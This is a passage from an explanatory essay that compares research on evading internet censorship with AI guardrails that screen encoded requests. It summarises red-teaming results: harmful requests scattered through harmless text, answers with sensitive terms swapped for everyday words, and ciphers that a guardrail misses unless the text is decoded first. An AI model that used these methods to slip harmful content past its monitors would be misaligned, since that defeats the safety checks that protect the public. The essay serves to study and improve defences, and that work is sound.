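# What censorship circumvention research says about guardrails facing novel encodings

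## How censors and AI guardrails look for disguised messages

Internet censorship circumvention is the use of technical means to reach websites and services that a government or network operator blocks. The blocker, called the censor, inspects traffic between users and the outside internet and stops some of it. Users disguise their traffic, the censor learns to recognise the disguise, and for about fifteen years researchers have measured how well each side does. Companies that run large language models now face a similar detection problem. They use guardrails, which are systems that detect and stop harmful requests or answers. Some users try to get past them with a novel encoding, which is a way of writing a request or an answer that nobody trained or programmed the guardrail to read.

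Researchers did the censorship studies to help people reach blocked information. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out how China's national filtering system recognises one class of disguised traffic, then shared their findings with the developers of circumvention tools. They say this helped millions of users get past the new blocking. An AI developer who uses this research is in the same technical position as the censors it was meant to defeat, because both inspect messages that other people wrote and decide which to stop. Their purposes differ, and the comparison does not equate keeping a citizen from the news with keeping a stranger from instructions for a weapon.

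### A censor between two cooperating parties

In *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*, Fifield (2017) calls the standard case the border firewall. The user is inside a network the censor controls, and the censor can watch, alter, inject or block any communication there. The censor does not control the user's computer or anything beyond the border. A direct connection to a banned site fails because the censor knows the site's address and blocks it, so the user connects to a proxy, a server outside the censor's control that relays blocked content. The proxy needs an address the censor has not yet blocked, and it has to hide both the content and the final destination from the censor.

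A user and a proxy cooperate, so they can run matching software, share a secret in advance and change both ends of the connection when the censor learns to block it. *SoK* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016) traces such a contest through the history of Tor, an anonymity network that many people came to use to get around censorship. China blocked Tor's website in 2008. In late 2009 it downloaded Tor's public list of relay servers and blocked their addresses. Tor's developers had prepared "bridges", relays with unlisted addresses, and the censor began collecting those addresses from the database that distributed them. By 2011 the firewall was recognising Tor by the distinctive list of ciphers its software offered when opening a connection. Detecting that list came to trigger active probing, in which the censor connects to a suspected proxy to see how it responds.

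How much a censor can learn from traffic depends on what the network must leave visible in order to work. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) starts with addresses. Every packet of data openly carries the sender's and recipient's addresses, along with port numbers that direct it to a particular program, because the network couldn't deliver it otherwise. The opening of a connection reveals more. Most encrypted web traffic uses a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data) called TLS, which begins with a handshake that is usually partly unencrypted. The unencrypted part often names the site the user wants. It also lists the versions and ciphers that the user's software supports, and the combination can identify the browser or application with fair probability. Even without a readable handshake, the first bytes of a connection tend to show which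 protocol it follows. Packet sizes and timings stay visible throughout, and they differ between types of content such as video and text.

When traffic is encrypted, a censor who has identified the protocol knows how the information is travelling but, as Hall and colleagues put it, "not the information itself". To get the information, the censor has to use other means, such as pressing website operators to search for it or requiring people to install monitoring software on their devices. Inspecting traffic beyond the address and port is also among the most resource-intensive censorship methods, and operators normally inspect a copy of the traffic to avoid slowing the original.

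A censor could stop all circumvention by disconnecting its country from the internet. Governments occasionally do this, but rarely for long, because they want most of what the internet brings. Circumvention researchers call the harm from mistakenly blocking legitimate traffic collateral damage, and Fifield treats it as what makes circumvention possible. The harm deters a censor only if the censor feels it. Blocking a hundred obscure foreign sites may not hurt the censor at all, but China has never blocked the code-hosting site GitHub for more than a few days, even though people use it to distribute circumvention software. The usual explanation is that the country's programmers cannot work without GitHub.

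Even a badly flawed tool gets past most censors while only a few people use it, and Fifield says the true test comes when it has enough users to deserve a response. That can happen quickly. Tschantz and colleagues describe VPN Gate, a volunteer relay service that launched in March 2013 and soon had more than 5,000 users in China. China's Great Firewall blocked its website and central server list three days after the launch.

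### Two families of disguise

Tschantz and colleagues sort the disguises into steganography, which makes traffic look like something the censor permits, and polymorphism, which makes traffic look unlike anything the censor forbids. Most tools do a little of both.

Two common ways to make proxy traffic look permitted are mimicry and tunnelling. Mimicry imitates a permitted protocol without running it. For example, SkypeMorph, a research design, sends packets whose sizes follow the pattern of a Skype video call when no Skype call is in progress. Tunnelling carries the proxy traffic inside a permitted protocol that is actually running, such as by hiding data in the encrypted voice or video of a real Skype call. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov argue in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013) that imitation is a fundamentally flawed approach and that tunnelling is the promising alternative. Fifield sees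 only a difference in degree of fidelity, with tunnelling usually at the higher end. They all agree that the censor must have a reason not to block the cover protocol. If hardly anyone uses it, even a perfect copy offers no protection, because the censor can block the original and the copy together.

Full encryption is the usual way to avoid looking like forbidden traffic. An ordinary TLS connection opens with a recognisable handshake, but fully encrypted traffic looks random from the first byte, so the censor has no fixed header to match. Developers nicknamed this "looks like nothing". Wu and colleagues think "looks like random" is more accurate, and the difference matters because ordinary connections seldom begin with random-looking bytes, so the randomness itself can give the traffic away. In November 2021 the Great Firewall began to exploit this, exempting traffic that resembled common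 protocols or readable text and blocking much of the rest.

Which disguise works depends on how the censor treats traffic it doesn't recognise. Random-looking traffic does well against a blocklist, which stops only what the censor recognises. An allowlist permits only recognised traffic, so random-looking traffic fails at once, while a good imitation of permitted traffic may pass. Allowlists cause more collateral damage, which is presumably why they have been uncommon. Tschantz and colleagues found two cases in their survey, Tunisia in 2009 and Iran in 2013. Hall and colleagues describe a later filter, deployed by Iran in 2020, that allowed three protocols on certain ports and cut off any connection there that it could not identify.

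### A guardrail around the model

When a user writes to an AI model, the company that owns the model also runs the guardrail, so there is no server at the other end helping the user get past it. Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes this training as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Separate monitors on requests and answers are now standard for the most capable models.

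An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one of each at Anthropic by training language models on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Their output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or word fragment), and the answer stops when the score passes a threshold. Text already on the user's screen stays there, so a late detection can be a partial failure.

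An output classifier that receives only the answer can miss a code that the user and the model settled on in the request, because the answer may look meaningless or innocent without that request. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, but this did not fully close the gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it. Some testers scattered fragments of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others had the model swap sensitive terms for everyday words, so that the answer on its own read as benign. The developers responded with an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the request and continues to do so as the answer is generated.

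These classifiers all work on text. An activation probe works on the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest version computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The attraction is price, since the model has already done the expensive part. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe covering every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some twenty thousand times as many. Their final system accordingly runs a probe on everything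 and sends only suspicious exchanges to a costlier classifier. The Great Firewall's use of cheap recognition to decide where to send its probes follows the same economy.

Guardrails can serve a censor directly. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 queries on politically sensitive topics, each in English and in two Chinese scripts, to five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They found filters on the user's query, on the model's answer and on the web searches that fed the answer. It is hard to tell from a filter's placement whether it protects the public or a government. The chatbots blocked queries very consistently and answers much less so. In some cases a nearly complete answer had reached the user's machine before it was blocked.

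### Why an encoded request can pass

A classifier learns to flag harmful text from examples, most of which are in plain words. An encoding changes the characters, but anyone who can decode it can still recover the meaning. If the model can decode a harmful request and the guardrail cannot, the guardrail receives an odd string unlike anything it learned to flag.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that converts a request into a numerical summary of its meaning and classifies the summary. Its developers tested it on 100 harmful requests in one widely known encoding. The guardrail flagged all 100 when the software decoded the text first, but only 7 without that step. Decoding first is a simple fix, but it only helps with encodings the developers expected.

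A guardrail may pass a disguised harmful message because it failed to decode it, or because it recovered the harmful content internally and returned "safe" anyway. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures. More training on verdicts can help a guardrail that recovers the content and misjudges it, but not one that never recovers it. The researchers trained a probe on a guardrail's activations for plain requests, applied it unchanged to encoded requests, and compared its reading with the guardrail's verdict. The evidence so far is narrow. In two open guardrails, their strictest test confirmed the second failure on only one encoding, a superficial one that leaves the original letters in place. On genuine ciphers the probe gave no usable reading, so they could not establish whether either guardrail had decoded anything.

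The two families of traffic disguise have rough counterparts in conversations with AI models. An answer in innocent substitute words resembles mimicry, since it passes for ordinary conversation. A request in cipher is closer to fully encrypted traffic, because its content is hidden but it is visibly unusual. A guardrail could in principle copy the allowlist censor and refuse whatever it cannot read, but it would then also block legitimate users who paste in program code, data files or text in uncommon languages.

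### Counting a detector's mistakes

Censors and guardrails can both miss forbidden items and flag legitimate ones, so any claim about either detector needs a figure for each error. Suppose a guardrail receives 100 forbidden requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, and flags 90 of the forbidden requests and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its true positive rate, the share of forbidden items it flags, is 90%. The 10 forbidden requests it misses are false negatives. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate items it flags, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

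Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold generally catches more forbidden items but also stops more legitimate ones. A true positive rate therefore means very little without the false positive rate, since a guardrail that blocked everything would have a true positive rate of 100%. The fraction of alarms that are false depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all traffic or requests that is actually forbidden.

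Published figures need to be read with attention to what each one counts. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared an activation probe with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. They set each detector to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, and found that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful material and the text monitor 72.7%. The 93.1% is a share of short chunks of a session, while the 5% is a share of whole sessions. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic for refusal. That figure includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so it is not quite a false positive rate, though it will be close to one if nearly all the traffic is legitimate.

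### Which advantages last

A censor has some advantages. The designer of an imitation has to reproduce every visible detail of the original, while the censor, as Houmansadr and colleagues argue, needs to find only a few discrepancies. It can test a suspected proxy by connecting to it, then block the address for everyone. It can also block a whole class of unfamiliar traffic without reading any of it, if it can tolerate the collateral damage. Users and tool developers adapt. Newer Tor tools, for instance, can require a secret before a proxy will respond, which defeats a simple probe. Fifield argues that a well-founded design can stay available even when it is popular, by making blocking too harmful to the censor, and he rejects the common view that blocking and evasion must follow each other in an endless cycle.

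Comparing the two settings suggests that an AI guardrail is better placed than a censor in some ways, and worse placed in others, when the other side adapts. A user and a proxy can agree on a secret where the censor cannot observe them. A user who wants to write to a model in code must either choose a code the model already knows or explain one in the conversation, where the guardrail also receives the explanation, although a guardrail much weaker than the model may be unable to follow it. The developer also has access to the model's activations, while a censor has no comparable access to the proxy. However, a censor can ignore a tool with a dozen users, while a developer guarding against help with weapons may not be able to ignore even one user.

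## Laboratory tests of traffic that imitates ordinary protocols

The argument that a censor needs to find only a few discrepancies rests on experiments by Houmansadr and colleagues on SkypeMorph, StegoTorus and CensorSpoofer, three research systems that relied on mimicry. The researchers ran the software on small test networks and looked for differences that a censor could use to distinguish it from the genuine applications.

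SkypeMorph begins with a real Skype login. The user's computer and the proxy exchange addresses and encryption keys through Skype's chat, then the user's computer starts a video call and drops it. Both then close Skype and exchange packets that imitate the call. StegoTorus spreads its traffic over several connections. One mode copies the packet pattern of recorded Skype calls, and another hides data inside what look like ordinary web requests and downloaded files. CensorSpoofer uses separate channels for sending and receiving, because a web user sends little and receives a lot. The user requests a page by email or instant message, and the server returns it disguised as one side of an internet phone call, with a forged sender address belonging to an uninvolved machine.

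The researchers classified censors by how much they can observe and by what they do. A local adversary controls a few devices, such as a Wi-Fi access point, and sees few connections. An "oblivious" state censor sees a great deal of traffic but has to judge packets almost as fast as they pass, while an "omniscient" one can store everything and analyse it later. Passive censors only watch, active ones delay, drop or alter packets in other people's connections, and "proactive" ones use active probing. The designers of all three systems had prepared for state censors, but nearly all the tests that follow required only a local adversary.

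### A Skype call with no control channel

A genuine Skype call at the time used two connections. Voice and video travelled over UDP, a transport protocol that sends packets without checking that they arrive. A second connection, over TCP, which does check, carried control signals and stayed open until the call ended. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus were designed to closely imitate the packet sizes of the first connection but omitted the second. Anyone running a single router could therefore recognise an imitated call by its missing control connection.

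The obvious repair is to open a second connection and send meaningless packets over it. The researchers considered hypothetical versions of both systems that did this and also fixed the other visible omissions. They then studied how real Skype responds to network interference. When they dropped a few packets from the video stream, activity on the control connection jumped, probably because the two ends were renegotiating the quality of the call. When they closed the control connection, the call ended at once. A dummy connection would produce neither effect, since nothing links it to the stream. Dropping a few packets only briefly lowers the quality of a genuine call, but closing the control connection ends it, so a censor would probably use that test only to confirm a small number of suspicions.

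The improved versions were hypothetical. The researchers measured the behaviour of genuine Skype and inferred that the imitation would fail, assuming that nobody would manage to copy the link between the two channels. Their claim that such copying is extremely difficult is plausible, but it is a judgement about engineering effort, not a measurement.

### Everything an imitation has to match

The control channel is one of twelve requirements. An imitation has to follow the protocol's specification, run all of its side channels, keep those channels in step with one another, and trigger any other protocols the original would. It has to react to errors and bad network conditions as the original does. It also has to reproduce the original's message formats, packet sizes and timings, along with the habits of its users and the differences between regions. Skype users in mainland China, for instance,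 ran a special version with surveillance built in, so a copy of any other version was likely to stand out there. Finally, the imitation has to match one specific piece of software, including its bugs, on one specific operating system.

None of the three systems came close to imitating an ordinary protocol convincingly. Internet providers and company networks already had simple tests for identifying Skype traffic, and the researchers applied seven groups of these to the two Skype imitations. SkypeMorph failed four groups and StegoTorus failed six. Both passed the group on packet sizes and timings, the features their designers had worked on.

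StegoTorus did even worse when it imitated a web server. The researchers sent it nine kinds of request, some deliberately faulty, and it did not reply to six. It answered "OK" to a request for a page that did not exist and to another that named a non-existent version of the protocol, where most real servers would return an error. CensorSpoofer has a flaw that cannot be fixed. A censor can send a message to the address the phone call appears to come from and check whether phone software answers. Because that address is forged, the CensorSpoofer server never receives the message and cannot answer it.

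The imitator has the harder task because a single failure may be enough for the censor to detect it. If a designer has a 95% chance of meeting each of the twelve requirements, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all twelve is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Houmansadr and colleagues add that a partial imitation can be worse than none, because recognising ordinary Tor traffic by its patterns takes fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections, while a short look at one connection exposes an imperfect imitation of Skype.

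The arithmetic leaves out cases where the censor mistakes genuine traffic for an imitation. A discrepancy is useful to the censor only if it is rare in genuine traffic, and old software, broken connections and odd configurations are common on real networks. The 2013 results show whether each imitation passed or failed, but include no false positive rate for using the tests on a live network.

The argument also depends on how much the imitated protocol exposes. A Skype call exposes a lot, whereas a conversation with an AI model has no control channel or error codes, and a text guardrail receives only the words. An answer disguised with innocent substitute words therefore has fewer details to get right than a fake video call, though it still has to make sense as the conversation it imitates.

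### Running the real protocol

FreeWave is an example of the tunnelling that Houmansadr and colleagues recommended instead of imitation. It turns internet traffic into sound, as a modem does, and plays the sound into a genuine Skype call. Because the call is genuine, so are its control channel, error handling and bugs. The researchers expected some oddities to remain, such as unusual packet sizes, but thought a censor would typically need to analyse many connections to find them.

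Geddes, Schuchard and Hopper (2013), in *Cover Your ACKs*, showed later the same year that running the real protocol is not enough either. They assumed perfect emulation and looked for places where the hidden traffic and its cover have different needs. They found three kinds of mismatch:

- **Architecture.** Skype tries to connect two callers directly and uses a relay only as a last resort. FreeWave depends on the relay to conceal its proxy, so the direct attempt gives away the proxy's address.
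- **Content.** Skype compresses sound into packets whose length depends on what it is compressing. Human speech produces widely varying lengths and a modem's tone produces much steadier ones, so the lengths give the modem away even though Skype has encrypted the call.
- **Reliability.** A video call can lose some packets and carry on. A web page or a file has to arrive complete.

The reliability mismatch lets a censor block the hidden traffic without first identifying it. SkypeMorph resends lost data when the receiver's acknowledgements show a gap. Geddes and colleagues stalled a SkypeMorph transfer indefinitely by dropping a handful of packets and delivering duplicates at a 5% rate, which did not affect the quality of voice calls. FreeWave's modem has to synchronise before it can send anything. In one possible configuration, it synchronises only at the start of a call, so a short burst of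 very heavy packet loss at that point prevents it from sending data, while a genuine caller would lose a few seconds of speech.

A censor could do this to every call on the network, and the proxies would fail without the censor having to identify them. Earlier research on Skype video had found that quality collapses once losses pass about 10%, so the researchers treated that as the most a censor could impose without doing too much damage to genuine calls. They tested a module taken from SkypeMorph's code and a modem they had rebuilt from FreeWave's published design, so their figures describe weaknesses in the designs, not how a tool performs in everyday use.

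Later systems were designed more carefully but still had this problem. Sun and Shmatikov (2024), in *Differential Degradation Vulnerabilities in Censorship Circumvention Systems*, examined two systems that use the encrypted channels of real applications. Snowflake carries Tor traffic over a data channel of WebRTC, a standard for live calls between browsers. Protozoa replaces the content of a WebRTC video call while matching its visible traffic. Both were vulnerable to a censor who worsens network conditions in ways that disrupt the hidden traffic more than the cover traffic.

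### The price of a close imitation

Closer imitation also slows data transfer. Dyer, Coull and Shrimpton (2015) built *Marionette*, a programmable system whose operator chooses how many features of a protocol to reproduce. For each setting, they sent a one-megabyte file between servers in Oregon and Virginia a hundred times and averaged the useful data delivered per second.

| What the imitation reproduced | Kind of traffic | Download speed |
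|---|---|---|
| The format of individual messages | Web, remote login, file sharing | 68.2 Mbps |
| Message formats and order, in a form that survives changes by a web proxy | Web | 5.8 Mbps |
| The protocol's rules across linked connections | File transfer | 6.6 Mbps |
| Message formats and order, plus the traffic statistics of one website | Web | 0.45 Mbps |

For the slowest setting, the researchers recorded ten visits to Amazon's website and matched the lengths of the responses, the number of requests per connection and the number of connections. This setting ran at 0.45 Mbps, about one-thirteenth the speed of the 5.8 Mbps web imitation. Comparing it with the 6.6 Mbps file-transfer imitation would slightly exaggerate how much matching these statistics slows traffic, because the two settings imitate different protocols.

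Much of the drop comes from the choice of website. Visits to Amazon involve many brief connections and very short messages, most commonly 43 bytes long, and the server spent 98.8% of its time waiting for the network. An imitation of a video site might well have run faster. Any faithful copy can carry no more data than the original would. Encoding conversations with AI models can have a comparable drawback, but it reduces the model's ability rather than its speed.

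Marionette also did well on the kind of test that StegoTorus had failed. Dyer and colleagues pointed three widely used scanning programs at Marionette servers posing as a web server, a file server and a remote login server. All three programs identified each disguise as the software it was imitating. But the researchers had first recorded what the programs send and prepared matching answers, so the result is little evidence of how Marionette would handle a new probe invented by a censor. They declined to give a formal security analysis, partly because so little was known about what censors could do.

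### What censors checked in practice

Tschantz and colleagues surveyed what censors had actually done and compared it with the tests in research papers. Censors had mostly used tests that needed fewer resources than those the researchers studied. The censors concentrated on how users find a proxy and connect to it, while much of the research examined traffic on connections that were already open.

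In 2011, Iran blocked Tor for several weeks by detecting a number in its encryption handshake that differed from the one ordinary software used. Iran later recognised Tor by the lifetime of its security certificates. Also in 2011, China was finding new Tor bridges in less than ten minutes by probing suspected ones.

Houmansadr and colleagues, who report these cases, would accept part of the objection. They too thought that real censors were more likely to look for small telltale deviations than to run elaborate statistics on a whole country's traffic, and several of their tests take very little work, such as checking a single packet for a missing header field. The objection is stronger against the tests that tamper with calls in progress, and against those of Geddes and colleagues. No censor had much reason to try any of these tests on these systems. In *obfsgen*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026)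 survey disguise tools and list SkypeMorph, StegoTorus and Marionette as prototypes that never came into wide use.

The 2013 experiments show that three prototypes were easy to tell from the applications they imitated. They don't establish the paper's broader claim that imitation is "unlikely to ever succeed", which also requires censors to look for the discrepancies and accept the consequences of acting on them. A poor disguise can last if the censor doesn't look, and some very simple ones worked in China after 2022. This is a problem for guardrail developers, because a disguise that is easy to detect can still get through until someone builds and runs the detector.

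The objection has also weakened over time. The most widely used circumvention tools now run real TLS, with code borrowed from popular browsers, so they in effect follow the 2013 advice. Because their bytes now look mostly ordinary, attention has moved to the sizes, timings and directions of their packets. China began blocking TLS-based tools in 2022. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) cites leaked source code from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering equipment to other governments. The code identifies circumvention tools by packet sizes and directions. Censors still limit how much they inspect, and have blocked tools based on a connection's first data packet alone.

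### Tests of traffic shape in late 2026

CenShaper and obfsgen, both from November 2026, make proxy traffic resemble ordinary TLS traffic. CenShaper imitates one particular web server for each proxy, while obfsgen imitates the general traffic of a chosen network. Their developers tested them against trained classifiers, using millions of real connections for comparison, and reported error rates, which the 2013 experiments lacked.

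Hussain and colleagues collected their ordinary traffic from a regional American internet provider that serves about a million people. They recorded about 12 million connections without their contents and used the first 20 data packets after each handshake. They tested four classifiers from earlier research. Three were neural networks, and the fourth, which did best, used decision trees. They set the false positive rate at 1%, a level they call generous to the censor.

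For the full test, an automated browser visited 2,000 websites through five proxy protocols, with CenShaper shaping the traffic. The detection rate depended heavily on the classifier's training data. When that data included imitations of every server in the test, the classifier detected 77% of the disguised connections. It detected 42% when trained only on imitations of other servers of the same web service, and 8.2% when trained only on imitations of other services. The disguise was equally good in all three cases. A guardrail facing a novel encoding is like the third classifier, because it has not been trained on examples of that encoding.

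The developers also tried an existing detection method that looks for signs of one encrypted connection running inside another. It caught between 86% and 90% of undisguised proxy connections at a 1% false positive rate, and about 3% once CenShaper was running. They had trained the detector only on undisguised proxies, so the drop shows how it performs against a disguise it wasn't trained on. A censor who collected fresh examples would probably do better, judging by the 77% figure.

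Wu, Du and colleagues collected 26 million usable connections over 33 days at a university's network gateway. They used six types of classifier to test obfsgen against three kinds of censor. A blocklisting censor trains on ordinary traffic and nine known tunnelling protocols. An allowlisting censor trains only on ordinary traffic and flags whatever looks abnormal. A white-box censor has the model that a particular deployment uses to shape its traffic, and can generate as many examples as it likes.

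They report each result as an AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen disguised connection higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best blocklisting classifier scored 1.0 on the older tunnels and at most 0.58 on obfsgen, while the best allowlisting classifier scored 0.97 and at most 0.64. The best white-box classifiers, which had access to the model, reached 0.76 and 0.84 on the system's two modes.

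A classifier with a high AUC can still miss most tunnels when the censor tolerates few false positives. The developers set the false positive rate at 0.6%, the rate that Wu, Sippe and colleagues had estimated for the Great Firewall's blocking of fully encrypted traffic. At that rate, the allowlisting classifier with an AUC of 0.97, which had learned from ordinary traffic, caught only 18.4% of the older tunnels. The blocklisting classifier, which had trained on such tunnels, caught all of them.

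| Disguise | What the classifier trained on, besides ordinary traffic | False positive rate | Disguised connections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenShaper | Imitations of every server in the test | 1% | 77% |
| CenShaper | Imitations of other servers for the same services | 1% | 42% |
| CenShaper | Imitations of other services | 1% | 8.2% |
| obfsgen | Nine older tunnelling protocols | 0.6% | 1.6–1.8% |
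| obfsgen | Nothing | 0.6% | 1.7–3.0% |
| obfsgen | Output of the deployment's own model | 0.6% | 5.2–7.8% |

The figures for the two systems do not show which disguise is better, because the ordinary traffic, classifiers and false positive rates differ. The obfsgen ranges cover its two modes and come from the classifier with the highest AUC in each case.

One of the obfsgen controls is directly relevant to the 2013 argument. The developers replayed the shapes of real connections through their software, with no generated traffic. White-box classifiers could still partly tell the replays from the originals, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.71, so part of the difference came from the mechanism that coordinates the two ends of the connection. Real connections have no such mechanism, and the developers see no good way to do without it. The system is also slow. On a typical path, one connection delivered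 about a third of the data the test application tried to send from the server.

Both sets of tests assume a much more limited censor than the 2013 study did. Hussain and colleagues exclude active probing and everything after the twentieth packet, and they have no comparable traffic from a country that censors the internet. Their classifiers also used timings recorded as the software released each packet, before the network could affect them. Measured on the network, CenShaper's client took about 11 milliseconds to begin its encryption handshake, compared with about 1 for ordinary proxy software. A censor might notice that delay, though the developers say they can fix it.

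The obfsgen classifiers examined one connection at a time, while a real censor can also count the connections a computer opens and measure how long each one lasts. Wu, Du and colleagues warn that traffic that resists the classifiers they chose might still be detected by one they did not try.

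## Field measurements of active probing and proxy discovery

The classifiers in those tests could only watch traffic. A working censor can also use active probing. Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues (2015), in *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers*, describe how China does this:

1. A monitor on the network picks out a connection that resembles a circumvention tool.
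2. The censor opens its own connection to the same server and behaves like a user of that tool.
3. The server reacts. If it has no way of checking who is connecting, it answers the censor as it would answer any user.
4. If the answer belongs to a banned protocol, the censor blocks the server.

The monitor can flag many ordinary servers by mistake, because the probe then rules most of them out. Suppose ten million servers are in use and 1,000 of them are proxies. A passive test flags 90% of the proxies and 1% of everything else, so the censor gets a list of 900 proxies and about 100,000 ordinary servers. Blocking the whole list would cause a lot of collateral damage. If a probe wrongly confirms only one ordinary server in 100,000, the list shrinks to the 900 proxies and about one ordinary server. This calculation assumes that probing can identify every proxy, and tool developers have since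 worked to make proxies that it can't identify.

### Probes against Tor

The public record begins in 2011, when Leif Nixon noticed in the logs of a remote-login server that Chinese addresses were sending it strings of apparently random bytes after genuine users had logged in from other Chinese addresses. In 2012 Tim Wilde investigated reports that China was blocking Tor bridges minutes after their first use, and found probers trying to set up Tor connections. By 2013 the probers were also looking for obfs2, a tool that wrapped Tor in another layer of encryption so that the traffic looked random. The operators of VPN Gate reported similar probes in 2014.

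These reports mostly described one server over a short period. Ensafi and colleagues ran Tor clients in China and private bridges on Amazon's cloud for three months, and searched more than five years of logs from a server that one of them operated. They also set up a bridge in France that accepted connections on about 600 ports, and connected to each port in turn from China. The firewall blocks combinations of address and port, so it treated every port as a separate bridge and probed each one.

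Half of the probes to the French server arrived within 552 milliseconds of the connection that triggered them. Wilde had seen probes arrive at 15-minute intervals, so the censor had apparently replaced a queue with a real-time system. About 12 hours later, the censor probed the same ports again, presumably to check whether the bridges were still running.

The researchers counted 16,083 prober addresses. In the server logs, 95% of the addresses appeared only once, so a proxy operator would gain little by blocking them. But the probes came from a small number of processes. Modern operating systems start each TCP connection from a random sequence number, but across hundreds of supposedly unrelated probers, these numbers rose steadily with the time of day.

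Probing worked well against plain Tor. The test clients reached their plain Tor bridges in 12% of attempts from one Chinese network and 2% from another. They reached bridges running obfs2 or its successor, obfs3, in 86% to 98% of attempts, although the censor could probe for both. Ensafi and colleagues found this surprising and had no explanation. The probers offered only versions of the Tor protocol that had been out of date since 2011. When the researchers made a bridge ignore clients offering only those versions, it kept receiving probes but stayed unblocked. Tor could not adopt this as a general defence because some genuine users still ran the old versions.

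### Shadowsocks servers as bait

Shadowsocks is a fully encrypted proxy protocol that is especially popular in China. Users there had reported blocked servers since 2017, mostly around political anniversaries and congresses, but little was known about how the censor found them. In 2020, Alice, Bob and colleagues, several of whom used pseudonyms, explained the method in *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks*.

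Researchers ran Shadowsocks servers in Britain and the United States for four months and had automated clients in China fetch web pages through them. Another server, which none of the clients contacted, received no probes, so the censor was evidently reacting to connections rather than scanning the internet at random. Across all the experiments, the researchers recorded 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses, all in China.

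The Shadowsocks servers received seven types of probe. In five of them, the censor replayed the first data packet of a genuine connection, either unchanged or with particular bytes altered. The other two consisted of apparently random data, with one type between 7 and 50 bytes long and the other always 221 bytes.

A server that keeps no record of earlier connections can accept an unchanged replay. The copied packet still carries valid proof of the password, so the server sends back data as it would to the real user. Random data cannot prove knowledge of the password, but the way a server responds to it can still identify the server. Some versions of Shadowsocks waited for more data if a probe was no longer than a certain length, and abruptly dropped the connection if it was longer. The short random probes came in groups of three neighbouring lengths, and several of these groups spanned a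 length at which some version's behaviour changed.

A censor could also use statistics to recognise one set of older versions. These servers decrypted incoming data without verifying it, then checked a field that could take 16 values, three of which were valid. A sufficiently long random probe therefore caused an immediate disconnection slightly more than 13 times in 16. Disconnections at that rate over a long series of probes would be strong evidence of such a server, though a single disconnection proves little. Alice and colleagues suspect that the censor does some analysis of this kind, because it sent each server a set of probes spread over hours, whereas one probe had been enough to identify a Tor server. They could not observe the analysis itself.

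The censor also probed in stages. One test server accepted connections for 310 hours without replying, and in that time it received only three of the seven probe types. Soon after the researchers set it to answer probers with random bytes, it began to receive further kinds of altered replay.

To find out what provoked the probes, the researchers replaced Shadowsocks with a program that sent a single packet of chosen length and randomness. One packet was enough. They measured randomness by Shannon entropy,

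H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the packet's bytes that have the value i. The result is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. The censor was almost four times as likely to replay a packet with an entropy of 7.2 as one with an entropy of 3.0. Length mattered as well. The program sent packets of up to 2,000 bytes, but nearly all the replays were between 160 and 700 bytes long, and certain lengths within that range were much more common than others. In a separate test, the researchers made a real Shadowsocks client split its opening message into smaller packets. Probing stopped within a few hours and resumed when they turned the splitting off.

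Even traffic that fitted the pattern seldom drew a probe. In those 310 hours, about 942,000 connections carrying highly random data drew about 4,800 probes, or about one for every 200 connections. That rate is still enough, because a proxy in regular use makes many connections and the censor needs to catch the server only once.

More than a fifth of the recorded packets were replayed within one second, and more than three quarters within 15 minutes. The shortest delay was 0.28 seconds and the longest was 570 hours, or nearly 24 days.

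The probes from the 12,300 addresses again came from a centralised system. Most TCP packets carry a timestamp, a counter that rises at a fixed rate from a starting point particular to the machine. When the researchers plotted the probes' timestamps against time, they fell on a few straight lines, whereas timestamps from thousands of separate computers would have been scattered. From these lines the researchers inferred at least seven processes, one of which accounted for the great majority of the probes. The true number could be higher, because two processes that started at about the same time would be hard to tell apart.

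The researchers learned less about blocking. They had used 63 machines as clients or servers since July 2019, and although the censor probed many of the servers intensively, it blocked only three. One was blocked after running for about 15 minutes, even though it had received fewer probes than others that stayed reachable. The researchers suggest that people may decide which suspected servers to block, which would fit the reports of more blocking at politically sensitive times. Another possibility is that the probes didn't work on the versions the researchers mostly used, since all three blocked servers ran other versions. However, users had reported that servers running the main versions were blocked too.

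### Servers that do not answer strangers

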